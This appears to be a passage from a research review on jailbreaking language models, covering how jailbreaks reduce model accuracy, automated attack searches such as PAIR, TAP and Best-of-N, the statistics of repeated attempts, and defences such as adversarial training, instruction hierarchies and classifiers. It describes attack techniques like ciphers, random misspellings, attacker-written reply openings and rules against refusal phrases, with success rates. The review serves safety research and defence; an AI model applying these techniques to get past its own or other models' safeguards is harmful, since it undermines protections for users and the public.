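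The real results varied about as much. On Llama 3.1 70B, the highest tax on grade-school maths was 91%, for an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt. The model normally got 93.9% of these problems right, so it got only about 8% right under the attack. A long prompt of examples reduced accuracy only slightly, but it got past refusal less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. Success rate and tax had no clear relation across attacks.

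Nikolić and colleagues also checked whether learning to refuse had damaged the model. When they told the model to ignore the instruction to refuse, its accuracy returned to normal, so the jailbreaks had caused the loss of accuracy.

Souly and colleagues had reported a different pattern a year earlier. They gave jailbroken requests to a model trained not to refuse, and jailbroken versions of 171 ordinary exam questions to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in other models tended to produce worse answers. But they measured refusal by searching for stock phrases. A jailbreak that confuses a model produces garbled text with neither refusal phrases nor good answers, so this method would create some of the pattern by itself. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring answers in a set format, which may be why they didn't find the same pattern.

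It is less clear how jailbreaks cause the loss. A rewriting attack may change the question, so the model could be correctly answering a different one. To prevent this, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model in one such attack not to change the core of the question. That attack still reduced accuracy on the hardest maths problems by more than 40%, but the rewriting model may have changed the questions despite the instruction.

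On the reworded problems, two rewriting attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. These attacks would look nearly perfect by success rate alone, because it doesn't measure the drop in accuracy.

### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model as for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for Claude. The researchers tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. They tested one of the models, Opus 4.6, both normally and with its longest reasoning before answering ("maximum thinking"). All four researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and they tested no other company's models.

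The table gives the average share of accuracy each model lost, calculated from the published scores. WMDP Bio mostly tests recall of biological facts, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions that take several steps of reasoning.

| Model | All five tests | WMDP Bio | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 33.0% | 39.5% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 13.7% | 26.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 10.0% | 23.7% |
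| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 6.9% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4% | 5.9% | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Most of the last model's average loss comes from one test, on planning DNA cloning experiments, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. It lost only 3.5% on average on the other four tests. Scores on the cloning test rise in steps of about three points, which suggests the test has only about 33 questions.

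The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. In the attacks that reduced performance most in Nikolić and colleagues' study, a second model rewrites the prompt. If the rewrite garbles the question, a more capable target can't recover what is missing. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, and 19 of their 28 jailbreaks put the text into a cipher, which preserves the whole question for any model that can decode it. In a check of transcripts from three models, Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and the models that decoded better also answered better. If this explanation is right, much of Haiku's loss comes from failing to read the question, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo failed with encoded text in 2023. How far better models close the remaining gap is part of the wider argument about scale.

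The two studies also measured lost ability slightly differently. Nikolić and colleagues left refused questions out of the tax, while Zhu and colleagues divided the number of correct answers by the total number of questions. Under the second method, refusing a harmless question because the prompt looked like a jailbreak would presumably count as lost ability, so the figures for Claude may include some refusals.

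Other features of the test probably make the losses look smaller than they would be for an attacker. All the questions were multiple choice, and a model can get a quarter of WMDP Bio right by guessing. Haiku's accuracy on that test fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a loss of 33%, but the loss is 47% if we count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the same correction only raises the loss from 2.3% to 3.2%, so the difference between the models remains. In some versions of the test, the model also saw the answer choices in plain text after working on the encoded question, whereas someone asking for instructions has no choices to offer. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best, with and without a jailbreak, on the reasonable assumption that a determined attacker would do the same.

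Jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more on reasoning questions than on recall questions. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. To measure how much reasoning each test needs, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' accuracy without a jailbreak when they could reason before answering and when they could not. Reasoning added about 25 points on GPQA Diamond and one on WMDP Bio. For the stronger models, jailbreaks tended to do the most damage on the tests where reasoning helped most. With only five tests, which also differ in subject and length, this pattern is suggestive at best. Zhu and colleagues think that handling a complicated jailbreak may use up capacity that the model needs for reasoning, but they did not test this.

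A preliminary experiment suggests that jailbreaks reduce performance more on longer tasks. The researchers gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful, which could search the web and delegate work to other copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question tests. The cipher jailbreaks required the model to write only in cipher, but it lapsed into plain text in a quarter to three quarters of its turns, so the 40% is not a good estimate of how much performance a more careful attacker would lose.

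## Automated search with query access, and what its success explains

Automatic judges make mistakes, but they are cheap and fast enough for researchers to replace the human attacker with a program. The program generates a prompt, sends it to the target model, uses the judge to evaluate the response, and tries again. It doesn't need the target's weights, so outsiders can use it on closed models. Such programs have found jailbreaks for most models researchers have tried them on, but it is much less clear that they have helped anyone understand why safety training fails.

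### The search problem

Start with a harmful request P that the target refuses. The program has to find a new prompt P′ for which

J(P, R) = 1

where R is the target's response to P′. J is the judge, which returns 1 if it accepts R as an answer to the original request and 0 if it doesn't. Andriushchenko and Flammarion state the problem this way. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, had given a slightly different version, in which the judge sees the new prompt along with the response. The original request matters because a program that keeps rewording it can drift into asking something harmless, and a helpful answer to that is no jailbreak.

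A target's responses to the same prompt usually vary, so P′ succeeds with some probability. Most searches stop at the first response the judge accepts, so they can return a prompt that would usually fail if sent again.

Searches differ mainly in what chooses the next prompt, called the proposer. They also differ in query budget, the number of prompts the program may send to the target for each request.

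### Refinement, trees and random variation

Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, in which the proposer is a second language model. It reads its own earlier prompts, the target's responses and the judge's verdicts, then writes a revised prompt. The researchers allowed at most 90 queries per request and divided them among many short runs because this worked better than a few long ones. On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 48% against GPT-4 and 73% against Gemini Pro, averaging about 24 queries per success. It succeeded on 4% against Llama 2 and on none against Claude 2.

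*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) replaced PAIR's single line of revisions with a branching search. Its method, TAP, writes several revisions of each prompt and discards any that have drifted off topic before sending the rest to the target. It then continues only from the prompts whose responses scored best. The researchers compared TAP with PAIR on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

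| Target | PAIR: success rate | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success rate | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| PaLM-2 | 86% | 27.6 | 98% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

"Tree of Attacks: Jailbreaking Black-Box LLMs Automatically" tested TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with one part removed at a time to see which parts mattered. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests. Success fell to 48% with only one revision per prompt, and to 72% without the off-topic check, which also led to more than twice as many queries as the full method.

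Best-of-N has no proposer in this sense. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request and sent new versions until one worked. Failed attempts had no effect on later ones. With up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, the method succeeded on 89% with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request to Claude succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 100 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 50% with GPT-4o, at a total cost of $9. The researchers read every response that the automatic judge had flagged, so false alarms don't explain these rates.

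These figures are all out of date because developers have replaced the models. They are still useful for comparing methods, because each comparison tested the methods on the same targets.

### Proposers trained by reinforcement learning

A proposer like PAIR's starts from scratch on each request. Researchers can instead train the proposer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the judge accepts the target's response, so that it applies what it has learned to new requests. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses this approach for goals the proposer didn't see in training, and starts from a model that has already had safety training.

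The largest published example is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker and several defending models against one another, using about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker, GPT-Red, found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model. It specialises in prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page. This is a different failure from answering a harmful request. GPT-Red also often received token probabilities, so it had more than black-box access.

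In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues had an untrained proposer try to make a GPT-5 model break its developer's instructions. With the same number of queries, revising one attack repeatedly worked better than making independent attempts, and the advantage grew as the number of queries increased. PAIR had done better with many short runs, perhaps because the proposers of 2023 were too weak to learn much from a long series of refusals.

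Training a proposer is difficult when the target refuses nearly everything, because a proposer that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. To address this, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, started with a copy of the target altered to rarely refuse, then restored its refusals step by step as the proposer improved. Altering the target requires its weights, but they also trained a proposer directly against the unaltered target, which requires only queries.

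They trained each proposer on eight harmful tasks and tested it on 39 others, allowing one attempt at a time. Against the open model Gemma 4 31B, the directly trained proposer succeeded 7.0% of the time and the one trained on altered copies 44.2%. An older method, which also uses an altered copy, reached 60.0%. Against gpt-oss-120b, the rates were much closer, at 56.4%, 54.3% and 62.8% in the same order. Query access was evidently enough for gpt-oss-120b but not for Gemma.

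### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

All of these methods try many times, and a success rate after many attempts is easy to misread. If one attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the past-tense experiment, 57% of requests to GPT-4o succeeded on the first attempt. If every request had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, a given request would fail on all 20 attempts only about once in 21 million times (0.43²⁰). Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that 12 of their 100 requests failed on all 20 attempts, a success rate of 88%.

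A pooled success rate doesn't show how difficulty is distributed across requests, so it can't confirm the obvious explanation that some requests are much harder than others. The table gives three invented sets of 100 requests, each with a 57% success rate on the first attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% for every request | 57% | 100% | 100% |
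| 65% for 88 requests, zero for 12 | 57% | 88% | 88% |
| 72% for 78 requests, 3% for 22 | 57% | 88% | 99% |

The second and third sets both match the observed results but differ in what they imply for safety. In the second, the model refuses 12 requests however many times an attacker tries, while in the third, repeated attempts eventually succeed on every request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 100% on GPT-4o with 100 attempts on a different set of 50 requests, which makes something like the third set more plausible. Counting successes separately for each request would distinguish the two sets better than either pooled rate.

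The formula also assumes that the attempts differ meaningfully from one another. If the proposer keeps writing nearly the same sentence and the target keeps giving nearly the same reply, 20 attempts are equivalent to far fewer. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by counting how many different responses the attempts produced.

Differences in difficulty also explain the odd shape of the Best-of-N results. Hughes and colleagues found that, for N attempts,

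−log(success rate) ≈ a · N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, in which progress slows down as N grows. They used it to predict the success rate after 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is puzzling, because for any single request the chance of continued failure should fall exponentially, which is much faster. They checked the same data and found that it did.

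The power law appears only in the average over requests. If some requests succeed on 10% of attempts, others on 1% and others on 0.1%, an even chance of success takes about 7, 69 and 693 attempts respectively. The easy requests succeed early, and each tenfold increase in attempts reaches a harder group. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law only if very hard requests are common enough. Every request eventually succeeded against Llama 3 8B, so it had no such hard group, and the success rate against it rose faster than a power law.

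*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this idea to estimate the success rate for a large budget from a few attempts per request. Evaluators can therefore learn a good deal about how many attempts an attack needs without running the full search. But the calculation only describes how difficulty is distributed and doesn't explain why one request is harder than another.

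### Does the curve reveal a mechanism?

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and claims to have found a mechanism behind the curve. Borrowing from the physics of glass, the model treats a jailbreak as an escape over a barrier. For one variation of one request, the probability of a harmful response is

p = exp(−α − η/T)

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. Here α is a barrier that belongs to the request, η is a further barrier that changes randomly with each variation of the prompt, and T is the setting that controls how random the responses are. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across requests. Biroli fitted them to results from 100 variations per request and used them to predict success rates for up to 10,000 variations, and for other values of T. On this account, the exponent b isn't constant and drifts as the number of attempts grows.

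These are real predictions, which are a more demanding test than fitting a curve to existing points. But they mainly test whether difficulty has roughly the distribution the formula implies. Many processes could produce that distribution, and calling α "baseline safety" doesn't show that safety training created it. The evidence also comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from noise added inside the model, which outsiders can't add to a closed one. Biroli says the mathematical model doesn't describe searches that learn from earlier attempts, such as PAIR.

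Sampling many responses to each variation of a request, as Biroli does, would still help outsiders, because it separates the luck of finding an effective variation from the luck of getting a harmful response to it. If wording matters, some variations should succeed often and others hardly ever, whereas all should do about equally well if only the randomness of responses matters.

Hughes and colleagues found that, with 500 attempts each, altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repeats of the unaltered one, depending on the model. When they reduced the randomness of the models' sampling and resent prompts that had worked before, most either worked consistently or failed consistently. So the exact wording matters, even when the changes mean nothing to a human reader.

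### What a successful search is evidence of

A successful search shows that a failure exists, provided the judge was right, but an unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that none exists. Burzyński and colleagues picked harmful tasks on which thousands of attempts by an untrained proposer had all failed, and trained a separate proposer for each task. Training directly against the unaltered target found no jailbreak in 11 of 12 combinations of task and target. Training on altered copies of the target found jailbreaks in all 12, although for some tasks they worked less than 1% of the time. Someone with only query access could easily have concluded that these models were safe on those tasks.

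Automated search also shows how many queries a jailbreak takes, but that number depends on the search method as much as on the target model. Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR with fewer than half as many queries, although the model's defenses were no weaker when TAP attacked it. A measured query count is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a better attacker would need.

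Testing whether jailbreaks transfer between models helps show whether the models share a weakness. Mehrotra and colleagues took 42 prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo and tried them on other models. Of these, 34 worked on GPT-4o, 10 on PaLM-2 and 6 on Claude 3 Opus. PaLM-2 was still easy to jailbreak with prompts found for it, since TAP succeeded on 98% of requests when it attacked the model directly. PaLM-2's weaknesses must therefore have differed from GPT-4 Turbo's in some way. The counts don't show how they differed, and researchers have looked for the internal causes of transfer in open models.

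The difficulty of a request carries over between models more reliably than the prompts do. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. One model with an unusual defence, trained to disrupt harmful output internally, correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others. This suggests that ordinary safety training leaves different companies' models vulnerable to similar requests. The correlations might also arise because judges accept answers to some requests more readily than to others.

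The case for treating search as explanation depends on results like these, which outsiders couldn't have found by writing prompts by hand. A search can also rule out supposed requirements for a jailbreak. Best-of-N can succeed with random misspellings, so a jailbreak doesn't need a clever argument or a plausible story. Competing objectives is a poor explanation for why misspellings work, as it is for strings of meaningless characters, but the cause could be either a gap in coverage or a brittle rule.

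The argument against treating a search's success as an explanation is that the search optimises only for success, so it can favour a prompt that mixes five causes over one that isolates a single cause. When Hughes and colleagues looked for patterns in the variations that worked, they found no significant relationship between the changes and the content of the request. They also gave the models lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts, and the models identified no difference between the two.

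When a search uses a language model as its proposer, the prompts it returns are readable but partly reflect the proposer's instructions, so they are less informative about the target than they look. Chao and colleagues told PAIR's proposer to use logical appeals, appeals to authority or role play. If most of the successful prompts involved role play, this could mean that the target is weak against role play or that the proposer is good at writing it. The proposer also explains in writing why each revision should work better than the last, but it can't see inside the target either, so these explanations are guesses. The search keeps a prompt that succeeds whether or not the guess behind it was right.

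Sorting the discovered prompts into competing objectives and mismatched generalization would have the same problem. Even if every prompt fitted only one category, the counts would describe the prompts that one proposer happened to write.

Researchers can get closer to a cause by experimenting on a discovered prompt. They could remove one element, such as the role play, send both versions many times and compare how often each succeeds. This takes many queries because discovered prompts are unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again, they got harmful responses only about 30% of the time. If removing an element cut a 30% rate to 15%, a researcher would need about 120 responses to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. They would also have to exclude the original success from the rate, since the search selected the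 prompt because of it.

### Attacks as training data

Developers have less practical need to know why attacks work if search supplies enough successful ones to train the model to resist them. OpenAI has used GPT-Red and its predecessors this way in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 is OpenAI's most robust model to prompt injection so far, but say that robustness is "far from solved". They trained the attacker alongside the defenders because a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks quickly learns to resist those patterns but stays vulnerable to attackers that adapt.

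In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most successful attacks are also the most useful examples for repairing a model. They measured how often each of ten categories of attack succeeded against an undefended Llama 3 8B. They then built a defence from each category alone and scored how much safer it made the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each defence put examples in the model's prompt and left its weights unchanged, so this wasn't training in the usual sense.

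| Attack category | Success rate | Rank by success | Defence score | Rank by defence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string of characters | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Rules against refusal phrases | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Across all ten categories, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.215. The most striking case is role play, which never worked on this model even though examples of it provided one of the best defences. An attack's success rate seems to be a poor guide to what a model can learn from it.

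The evidence for this is weaker than the ranks suggest. With ten categories, a correlation of 0.215 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The optimised strings came seventh but scored only 0.058 below the best category, so small errors could have reordered the top seven.

A second experiment, on a different small model, supports the conclusion for pairs of attacks but less so for larger sets. A defence built from the two most successful categories scored 0.572, while randomly chosen pairs averaged 0.618 and the best pair Zhou and colleagues found scored 0.854. With four categories, choosing by success rate scored 0.861, much better than the 0.534 for random sets but below the 0.940 for the best set they found. They suggest that two attacks can be redundant when they expose the same weakness, so the second adds little to the defence. This overlap doesn't show up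 in success rates, which are measured separately for each attack.

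## Safety-capability parity: whether scale or better training closes the gap

In 2023, Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the models they guard, a requirement they called safety-capability parity. They also argued that making models larger would not make safety improve at least as fast as ability, which is what developers hope for when they train each new model on the latest attacks.

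### The case against relying on scale

A developer who uses a larger model and more data but keeps the same training method is still training on the same objective. If that objective rewards the model for staying close to an earlier version and for predicting ordinary text, both rewards can still work against refusal. As evidence, Wei and colleagues noted that the same kinds of attack worked on GPT-4 as on GPT-3, although some prompts needed rewording.

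The larger model also gains abilities that nobody wrote safety examples for. GPT-4, for instance, couldn't reliably follow instructions in a simple letter-substitution cipher, and Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might. Each new ability gives users another way to express a harmful request, and they can combine several. Going from 10 ways of altering a request to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190, and groups of three from 120 to 1,140. Developers can't write refusals for every combination, so safety depends on how well refusal generalizes.

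Parity follows if a guard has to interpret an attack to stop it. A filter that can't decode an encoded request can't detect the harm in it. People face the same problem when they label responses for safety training, and Wei and colleagues expected it to get worse as models learned subtler ways of hiding meaning in text.

Wei and colleagues thought complete protection would probably require guards about as sophisticated as the model itself, but they didn't define "sophisticated". It could mean only that a guard must detect harm in every form the model can interpret, which is hard to dispute. It could also mean that the guard needs about as much general ability as the model, which would rule out simple filters. They seem to have meant the second, stronger claim, since they compared the guard to the model itself.

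### What the argument predicted

Comparing frontier models does not isolate the effect of scale, because companies also change their training methods between releases. Researchers can still check the argument's implications against later models.

One prediction is that attacks that set a model's goals against each other will keep working. Luo and Han tried two of the simplest such attacks from the Berkeley study on later models, with five queries for each of 100 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests got a harmful answer.

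| Instruction added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| Begin with an agreeable opening | 87 | 6 | 4 |
| Avoid the usual language of refusals | 92 | 38 | 8 |

The rules against refusal phrases still made GPT-4o fail about five times as often, as the argument predicts. On Claude Sonnet 4 they added only three failures, which could easily be chance, and the required opening no longer helped the attack on either of the newer models. Wei and colleagues could reply that these prompts need updating, since they claimed only that the underlying principle would survive. But they could say this whenever an old prompt stops working, which makes the prediction very hard to refute.

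A model can also become more vulnerable to one such attack while improving in other ways. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to attacks in which the attacker wrote the opening of its reply.

The argument also implies that new abilities will bring new vulnerabilities. The stronger Claude models did have a new ability, since they could decode ciphers that the weaker ones couldn't, but Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions and didn't test whether the models would refuse harmful ones. Even in 2023, greater ability both helped and hurt safety. An attack that banned long words succeeded on 69% of the curated requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22% with GPT-4, but the most complicated attacks failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it couldn't understand them. GPT-4's weakness to encoded text also nearly disappeared later that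 year, so a new ability may create a vulnerability that developers can later fix.

Wei and colleagues' prediction that training against particular attacks would leave others working has better support. Popular role-play prompts had almost stopped working on the later models that Luo and Han tested, probably because developers had trained against fixed personas, but disguising the request as another task still worked.

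The same unevenness appears across subjects. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting against some kinds of misuse. The model was the same size in both cases, so size can't explain the roughly thirtyfold difference in time.

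Wei and colleagues expected an arms race in which models would help defeat their own safeguards. In one of their methods, GPT-4 identified the sensitive words in a request so that the researchers could disguise them. This succeeded on 34% of the curated requests against GPT-4 and 59% against Claude. Automated search has since taken this approach much further, and it has also helped defenders, who can train on the attacks it finds.

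### Ranking goals and instructions

If jailbreaks exploit a conflict between goals, a developer can try to settle the conflict in advance through goal prioritisation, which means instructing or training the model to put safety first whenever it conflicts with helpfulness. In the toy model of competing objectives, this increases the reward for refusing relative to complying on harmful prompts and leaves the rewards on harmless prompts unchanged. Goal prioritisation only works if the model recognises the conflict, so it offers little protection against a harmful request disguised as an innocent one.

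An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI trains its models to give its own rules and the developer's instructions priority over the user's. If the developer's instructions forbid help with theft, a user's demand for a cheerful opening shouldn't override them. The hierarchy helps less when the harmful request and the demand for a cheerful opening come from the same user and no higher-ranked instruction covers the subject, because the model still has to rely on its refusal training.

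The published scores are high, but they don't show how much the instruction hierarchy contributed. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* gives a score of 0.86 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models on conflicts between system and developer instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, withstood 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions. The tests used different attacks, and OpenAI had also trained Astra against automated attackers.

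Changing the training objective while keeping the model fixed gives a more informative test. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, did this with two small open models. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For safety training, each pair consists of a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. DPO raises the refusal's score with a strength proportional to

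w = r_hᵝ / (r_sᵝ + r_hᵝ)

Here r_s is the refusal's current probability divided by its probability before training, and r_h is the same ratio for the harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.5. Both ratios start at 1, so w starts at 0.5. If training makes the harmful answer 100 times less likely and leaves the refusal unchanged, w falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Training then almost stops strengthening the refusal, even though the refusal is no more likely than before. An attacker who finds another way to get a harmful answer may meet little resistance.

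Their dual-objective method trains the model to refuse with constant strength and separately makes harmful answers less likely. A weighted version puts extra emphasis on words that turn a response into a refusal, such as "cannot". For all the trained versions of Llama-3 8B in the table, the researchers also used examples in which a harmful answer had already begun and the correct continuation was a refusal.

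| Training | Success: attacker writes the opening | Success: optimised string of characters | Success: gradual escalation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Imitating refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| Dual-objective | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| Weighted dual-objective | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

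The dual-objective method clearly did better than DPO when the attacker wrote the opening of the model's response, so the choice of objective matters. It barely changed overrefusal, although the weighted version raised it by about three points.

This only partly supports competing objectives, because just imitating refusals brought the success rate down to 7.1%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the interrupted answers, which taught the model to refuse in a situation that its earlier safety training had probably neglected. That looks more like repairing mismatched generalization. Better examples, without any change to pretraining, can apparently counter an attack that relies on the model's tendency to continue what it has begun.

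Gradual escalation was much harder to fix. Zhao and colleagues suggested this was because their refusal training included no long or multi-turn conversations, another explanation based on coverage. On the other model, Gemma-2 2B, the weighted method reduced the success rate of escalation from 55.4% to 34.7%, so some of the benefit can carry over.

One of their measurements does fit the original argument that the objective's penalty for moving away from the earlier model works against refusal. The models whose word probabilities had moved furthest from the earlier model's were the most resistant to prewritten openings. But Zhao and colleagues compared only a handful of training methods, and a model could move just as far in a direction that made it less safe.

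### More varied refusals, and reasoning about the rules

The obvious way to fix mismatched generalization is to add the missing examples to training. In the past-tense experiment, adding a few hundred refusals stopped the attack on new requests but increased overrefusal. OpenAI has since tried something similar on a much larger scale, using automated attackers, including GPT-Red, for Astra's adversarial training. It also released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it says used the same types of data and training.

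OpenAI tested the models on fixed sets of attacks. Half the attacks in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model refused without the help of the separate filters OpenAI uses in its products.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
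| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

Luna scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's main tests of biological ability but refused far more of the biology attacks. Greater ability can't explain that improvement, so the new training presumably does. Within the GPT-6 family, Astra did best in every category, which might mean that more capable models learn more from the same kind of safety training. But OpenAI doesn't say that it gave all three models the same amount of that training.

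The gap between the old and new models is probably exaggerated. The attackers had instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so their prompts suited those models' weaknesses. A new model can resist such prompts and still be easy to attack directly. PaLM-2, for example, resisted most prompts found for GPT-4 Turbo, but the same search nearly always succeeded when run against PaLM-2 itself. Using a separate attacker for half the test checks whether the training generalizes across attackers but doesn't remove this bias.

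OpenAI also tested the models against attackers that could adapt over several turns, and counted a defence as successful only if it survived every attempt. Astra again did better than earlier models. This is stronger evidence because the attackers could respond to Astra's answers and OpenAI hadn't used these attackers in training.

Whether safer models refuse more harmless requests depends on the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra both handles harmful requests more safely and avoids more unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol. In biology, however, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, while the share of the most severe requests handled safely rose from 94.3% to 99.8%. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's higher robustness scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in its coding tool, where Sonnet 5 refused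 malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Another repair, deliberative alignment, is meant to avoid the need for examples of every wording. A developer trains the model to recall written safety rules and reason about how they apply before it answers. In principle, safety could then extend as far as capability, because the model uses the same understanding to interpret an unusual request and to decide whether the rules allow it. OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow its policies and resist attempts to get around them.

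Reasoning about a request doesn't guarantee a refusal. In the past-tense study, OpenAI's early o1 models sometimes noted possible harm and then answered anyway. Later models may well reason about the rules better, but we can't tell from Astra's scores how much this helps, since OpenAI combined training in this kind of reasoning with large numbers of adversarial examples.

### Can a smaller guard protect a larger model?

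Developers also put separate classifiers around a model to block harmful prompts and responses. These classifiers challenge strict parity because a classifier that runs on every message must use little compute, so it will usually be smaller than the model it guards.

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one such system. Anthropic wrote rules for what Claude may and may not help with, used them to generate artificial examples, and trained classifiers on those examples. Anthropic reports that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

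A small guard might work because it only has to recognise a few dangerous subjects, whereas the model has to answer questions about almost anything. The guard can also check the response, which may be undisguised even when the request was disguised. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on sensitive subjects and passes these to a slower model trained to reason about safety, so the slower model has fewer conversations to process.

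For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the guarded model's internal activations. These could address Wei and colleagues' example of a filter that can't decode an encoded request. If the guarded model has already decoded the request, a classifier might detect its subject from the activations, even if it can't decode the request itself. An outsider's filter would not have access to those activations.

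Zhu and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifiers with 25 harmful biology requests. Most of their 28 jailbreaks, which were largely ciphers, almost never got past the classifiers. Some of the more complicated ciphers avoided a block on 52% to 92% of requests, as parity would predict if the classifiers couldn't read them. However, these figures count every exchange that wasn't blocked, including any in which Claude misread the request or refused. Those ciphers also reduced Claude's accuracy on harmless questions by about a third. Zhu and colleagues report that by 2026 automated black-box search had also got past deployed classifiers.

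Strict parity is hard to defend on this evidence. Small guards stop many attacks on much larger models, so a guard can be useful without being as capable as the model it protects. Equal capability isn't sufficient either, because a model that relies on its own refusals has a guard as capable as itself and still fails. The weaker reading is easier to defend, because a guard does need some way to recognise harm in any form the model can understand.

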